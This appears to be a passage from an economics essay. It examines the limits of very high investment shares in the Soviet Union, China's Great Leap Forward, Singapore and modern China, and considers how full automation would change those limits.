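Because capital grew faster than output, each unit of capital produced less every year. The government then had to invest a larger share of output just to keep capital growing at the same rate.

In 1970 the economist Martin Weitzman proposed that the Soviet Union was running out of workers to operate its machines. He estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. It is zero if every machine needs a fixed crew and one in the usual formula for an ordinary economy. Weitzman's estimate was 0.4. With his numbers, output is approximately

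Y = (0.64 × K^(−1.48) + 0.36 × L^(−1.48))^(−1/1.48)

If capital and labour both start at 1 and labour stays fixed, the first doubling of capital raises output by 43 per cent, the second by 21 and the third by 9. No amount of capital can more than double the initial output. If the elasticity were one, every doubling would raise output by 56 per cent. Allen put Weitzman's formula into a simple growth model with the actual investment shares. The model reproduced the rapid early growth and came within 10 per cent of actual Soviet output per person in 1989.

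There were signs of a labour shortage. Unfilled jobs on the first shift rose from 1 per cent in 1960 to 12 per cent in 1985. In the 1970s a Soviet planning official reported that 10 to 12 per cent of new capital stood idle because there was nobody to operate it.

Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, repeated Weitzman's analysis with later data and found an elasticity of 0.37. They noted that Japan and South Korea had relied just as heavily on accumulating capital without stagnating, and concluded that the difference was how poorly Soviet capital replaced labour. An earlier version of their paper, *The Soviet economic decline* (1994), raised the possibility that other countries growing this way would eventually stagnate too.

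Their estimate is sensitive to the choice of model and data. Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found that their equation made the level of productivity jump at the start of each decade, when only its growth rate should have changed. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, reports that correcting this error raises the elasticity to 0.75, with a much wider margin of error. In the corrected estimates, productivity growth falls steadily from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1950s to slightly below zero in the 1980s. Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the criticism but still found a low elasticity after changing their model. Saul also found that replacing the CIA's figures for output and labour with those of the Conference Board, a business research group, raised the elasticity from 0.37 to 0.69.

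Allen thinks the Soviet economy only appeared to have a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labor because its leaders invested in the wrong things. If planners put machines in exhausted mines, capital would grow while output stood still, and statisticians who saw this would conclude that machines cannot replace workers.

Between 1975 and 1985, the capital stock of the Soviet coal industry grew by 62 per cent and its workforce by a quarter, but it produced only 4 per cent more coal. The easily accessible coal in Ukraine was running out, and the planners moved production to Siberia at enormous cost instead of importing fuel or using less. In iron and steel, capital grew by 55 per cent and output by 10 per cent. By the 1980s, about 80 per cent of investment in the industry went into refitting and expanding old works, although adding capacity to them cost 55 per cent more than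 building on a new site. The new equipment did not save labour either. Russian plants refitted in the early 1970s ended up with 18 per cent more workers.

His other argument rests on Japan, which raised its investment share as much as the Soviet Union did. Japan started from a lower income in 1950, yet by 1989 it produced two and a half times as much per person as the Soviet Union. Japanese steelmakers built nine very large mills on the coast and bought the cheapest ore and coal they could find worldwide.

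Allen also blames the arms race for the slowdown. The extra defence spending was too small to reduce investment much, but the military took scientists and engineers away from civilian industry. If this loss of staff caused the whole fall in productivity growth, it accounts for more than half of the slowdown.

Full automation would have ended the Soviet slowdown if Weitzman was right, but if Allen was right, it would have filled the empty shifts at the coal mines without increasing the amount of coal in the ground. The industry figures support Allen's explanation, because a general shortage of labour can hardly explain why electricity generation kept growing almost as fast as its capital stock while coal output did not. But the idle machines and unfilled jobs were real, so the shortage of workers probably caused part of the slowdown.

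### The Great Leap Forward

China's first attempt at a very high investment share ended in the deadliest famine on record. Early in 1958 Mao Zedong's government announced that Chinese industry would overtake Britain's within fifteen years. Investment rose from 24.9 per cent of national income in 1957 to 43.8 per cent in 1959, according to *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang 2001). This measure of national income leaves out most services, so investment's share of GDP was lower. Most of the investment went into heavy industry.

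The Chinese government believed that large collective farms had made agriculture far more productive. Local officials competed to report impossible harvests, and the official estimate for 1958 was 375 million tonnes of grain. Statisticians later cut it to 200 million, hardly more than the year before. Because grain seemed plentiful, the government moved 38 million workers off the farms in a single year and encouraged farmers to plant less of it. Grain output fell by 15 per cent in 1959 and another 16 per cent in 1960.

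While harvests were shrinking, the state raised its grain purchases from 46 million tonnes in 1957 to 64 million in 1959 and increased exports. The grain left in the countryside fell from 273 kilograms per person to 193, and then to 182 in 1960. Demographers estimate that between 18 and 30 million people died. The 1959 harvest would still have been enough to keep everyone alive if the government had left more of it in the villages.

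An and colleagues explain the second fall in output by treating food as a kind of investment, because a farmer who eats too little in winter cannot plant properly in spring. Using data from 25 provinces, they attribute 52 per cent of the collapse in grain output to excessive procurement, 29 per cent to the diversion of labour and land, and 16 per cent to bad weather, which the government blamed. In the version published in 2005, *The Great Leap Forward*, Li and Yang lowered the combined share for procurement and diversion to 61 per cent.

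The high share lasted about three years. The government sent tens of millions of people back to the countryside, and by 1962 investment had fallen to 15.4 per cent of GDP, the lowest figure in CEIC's series. Grain output did not pass its 1957 level until 1966. Much of the investment was also worthless. Official steel output more than tripled, but it included low-quality iron from backyard furnaces that villagers built from mud and brick.

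### Singapore's compulsory saving

Singapore invested nearly as large a share of its output as China did during the Great Leap Forward, and it became rich. Its government made people save through the Central Provident Fund, to which workers and their employers each contributed 5 per cent of wages in 1955 and 25 per cent by 1984. By then, an amount equal to half of a typical worker's nominal wage went into an account reserved for retirement, a home and a few other purposes. The government also ran budget surpluses, and foreign companies built many of the factories. By the mid-1980s households consumed less than half of GDP.

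In *A Tale of Two Cities* (1992), Young estimated how much of Singapore's growth came from this investment, using the same kind of growth accounting as Field used for American manufacturing. He found that productivity growth was "next to nil" and that Singapore had grown by adding workers, education and above all capital. Hong Kong, which steadily invested about 20 per cent of its output, had made real gains in productivity. In *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1994), Young reported that output per person in Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan had grown by an average of 6 to 7 per cent a year.

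Hong Kong's people could therefore consume a much larger share of a similarly fast-growing income. This suggests that Singapore's households gave up a lot of consumption for little extra growth, but the calculation is disputed. Chang-Tai Hsieh later pointed out that if Young was right, the return on capital in Singapore should have fallen steeply, but market data showed no such fall. Hsieh estimated that Singapore's productivity had grown by about 2 per cent a year.

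Singapore's investment share fell after a recession in 1985, when the government cut the employers' contribution from 25 to 10 per cent of wages to make labour cheaper. Investment has since dropped to about a quarter of GDP. Singapore still saves much more than that and invests the difference abroad. A small country can invest abroad when it runs short of good projects at home, but a world that saved too much would have nowhere else to invest.

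Singaporeans seem to have tolerated compulsory saving because their incomes grew quickly and most families got a home through it. They could not easily have voted against it, since one party has governed throughout. But the savings were at least held in each worker's name, unlike those that Soviet planners extracted.

### China since 2000

Modern China invested a larger share of output than it did during the Great Leap, while its people became much better off. Household consumption fell from 45 per cent of output in 1997 to 35 per cent in 2010. Output meanwhile more than tripled by official figures, so household consumption still rose to more than two and a half times its 1997 level. This is the best evidence that a population will tolerate a very low consumption share for a long time if consumption itself keeps growing.

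In 2023 investment was 41.1 per cent of China's GDP and government consumption was 16.5 per cent, according to CEIC's *China Public Consumption*. That left about 42 per cent for household consumption and net exports together. By comparison, American household consumption was 48 per cent of GDP in 1944, at the height of the war.

Chinese households chose only part of the saving that funded this investment. Families put money aside for illness, old age and their children's education because the country had little social insurance. But workers' share of national income also fell, from 53 per cent in 1997 to 47 per cent in 2010, and companies kept most of their profits. State-controlled banks paid depositors very little and lent the money to industry and local governments. Heavy industry had 2.4 times as much capital as light industry in 1997 and four times as much in 2010, a shift similar to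 the one in Feldman's model.

For at least twenty years, economists have argued about whether China's investment share was too high. *The Return to Capital in China* (2006) explains that more capital could bring high returns in a poor country, which has little capital per worker, but that poor education, backward technology and weak institutions might prevent this. At the time, extra capital still seemed to yield as much in China as in the major rich economies, with no clear sign of a decline.

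Assessments of China's investment became harsher after the government responded to the financial crisis with a huge investment programme. Fortune (2014) reported an estimate by two Chinese scholars that the country had wasted $10.8 trillion of investment since 1997, $6.8 trillion of it after 2009. They relied partly on the incremental capital-output ratio, the amount of investment that goes with one extra unit of yearly output. This ratio was 2.6 between 1979 and 1996 and had since risen by half. They also found that the completion rate of investment projects had fallen from more than 74 per cent in the late 1990s to less than 60 per cent.

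Both measures can worsen without any waste. The ratio rises whenever capital grows faster than the workforce, even if every project is sensible, and the completion rate falls when a country starts many large projects at once. Still, the ratio has got much worse since then. China now invests about 40 per cent of GDP and officially grows by 5 per cent a year, which gives a ratio of 8. In the simple model, an A of 0.6 corresponds to a ratio of less than 2.

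The true ratio may be higher than 8. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy* estimates that output grew by only 2.5 to 3 per cent in 2025, which would put the ratio between about 13 and 16. Rhodium, a research firm, disagrees with the official figures mainly about investment. In the monthly survey, fixed-asset investment from July to November 2025 was 11 per cent lower than a year earlier, yet the official accounts had investment adding to growth in the third quarter.

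China's official yearly data also show a decline in investment's share of GDP. Trading Economics, whose series runs to 2025, lists 2024 as the record year for fixed investment, at 53.5 trillion yuan. Xinhua's *China's GDP grows 5% in 2025, hitting annual target* (2026) puts GDP in 2025 at 140.2 trillion yuan. Fixed investment was therefore at most 38 per cent of GDP in 2025, not counting changes in inventories. The share has drifted down since 2011 because there are fewer profitable things to build, especially since the housing market slumped in 2021. Public anger about low consumption seems to have had little to do with the decline.

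### What full automation would change

Automation would most clearly remove the shortage of labour, and with it the diminishing returns that Weitzman describes in the Soviet Union and Young describes in Singapore, and that contributed to China's slowdown. Automation would also make Feldman's model much more realistic than it was in 1928.

Some investment would still be misdirected, but a productive economy could tolerate a lot of waste. Suppose that A is 0.6 and reinvestment jumps from 20 to 50 per cent of output. If all the additional investment is useful, consumption takes 2.6 years to overtake the path it would have followed with reinvestment at 20 per cent. That rises to 4.4 years if 40 per cent of the additional investment is wasted, and to 13 years if 80 per cent is wasted. At an A of 0.1, wasting 40 per cent would lengthen the wait from 16 years to 26.

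Some of the old causes of waste might disappear. Machines that record their own output would make it harder for officials to make up harvest figures. They would also have given Soviet planners the data they needed to save energy, which they could not do because most factories had no meters. But better data would not have stopped the planners from developing Siberia. They knew it was expensive and did it anyway because they wanted the country to be self-sufficient. Governments that reinvest to outgrow a rival would have the same reason to avoid imports, so they could easily repeat the mistake.

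Machine makers that sell mostly to each other also face fewer checks on their mistakes. A car company finds out within a year or two whether people want its cars. An economy that puts most of its output into capital goods could build the wrong ones for much longer before anyone noticed, as China did with some of its housing.

Automation also would not stop a government or a group of owners from holding down consumption, and it would remove one of the penalties for doing so. Mao's government had to retreat partly because starving farmers could not grow food for the cities, but robots would keep working however little people had to eat.

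These cases provide less evidence about political resistance than about the other limits, because most of the governments did not have to win competitive elections. Japan's did, and the country still raised its investment share to 38 per cent. Japanese households saved a great deal without much compulsion, but for much of that time their wages were rising by several per cent a year, which could not happen in an economy where machines did all the work.
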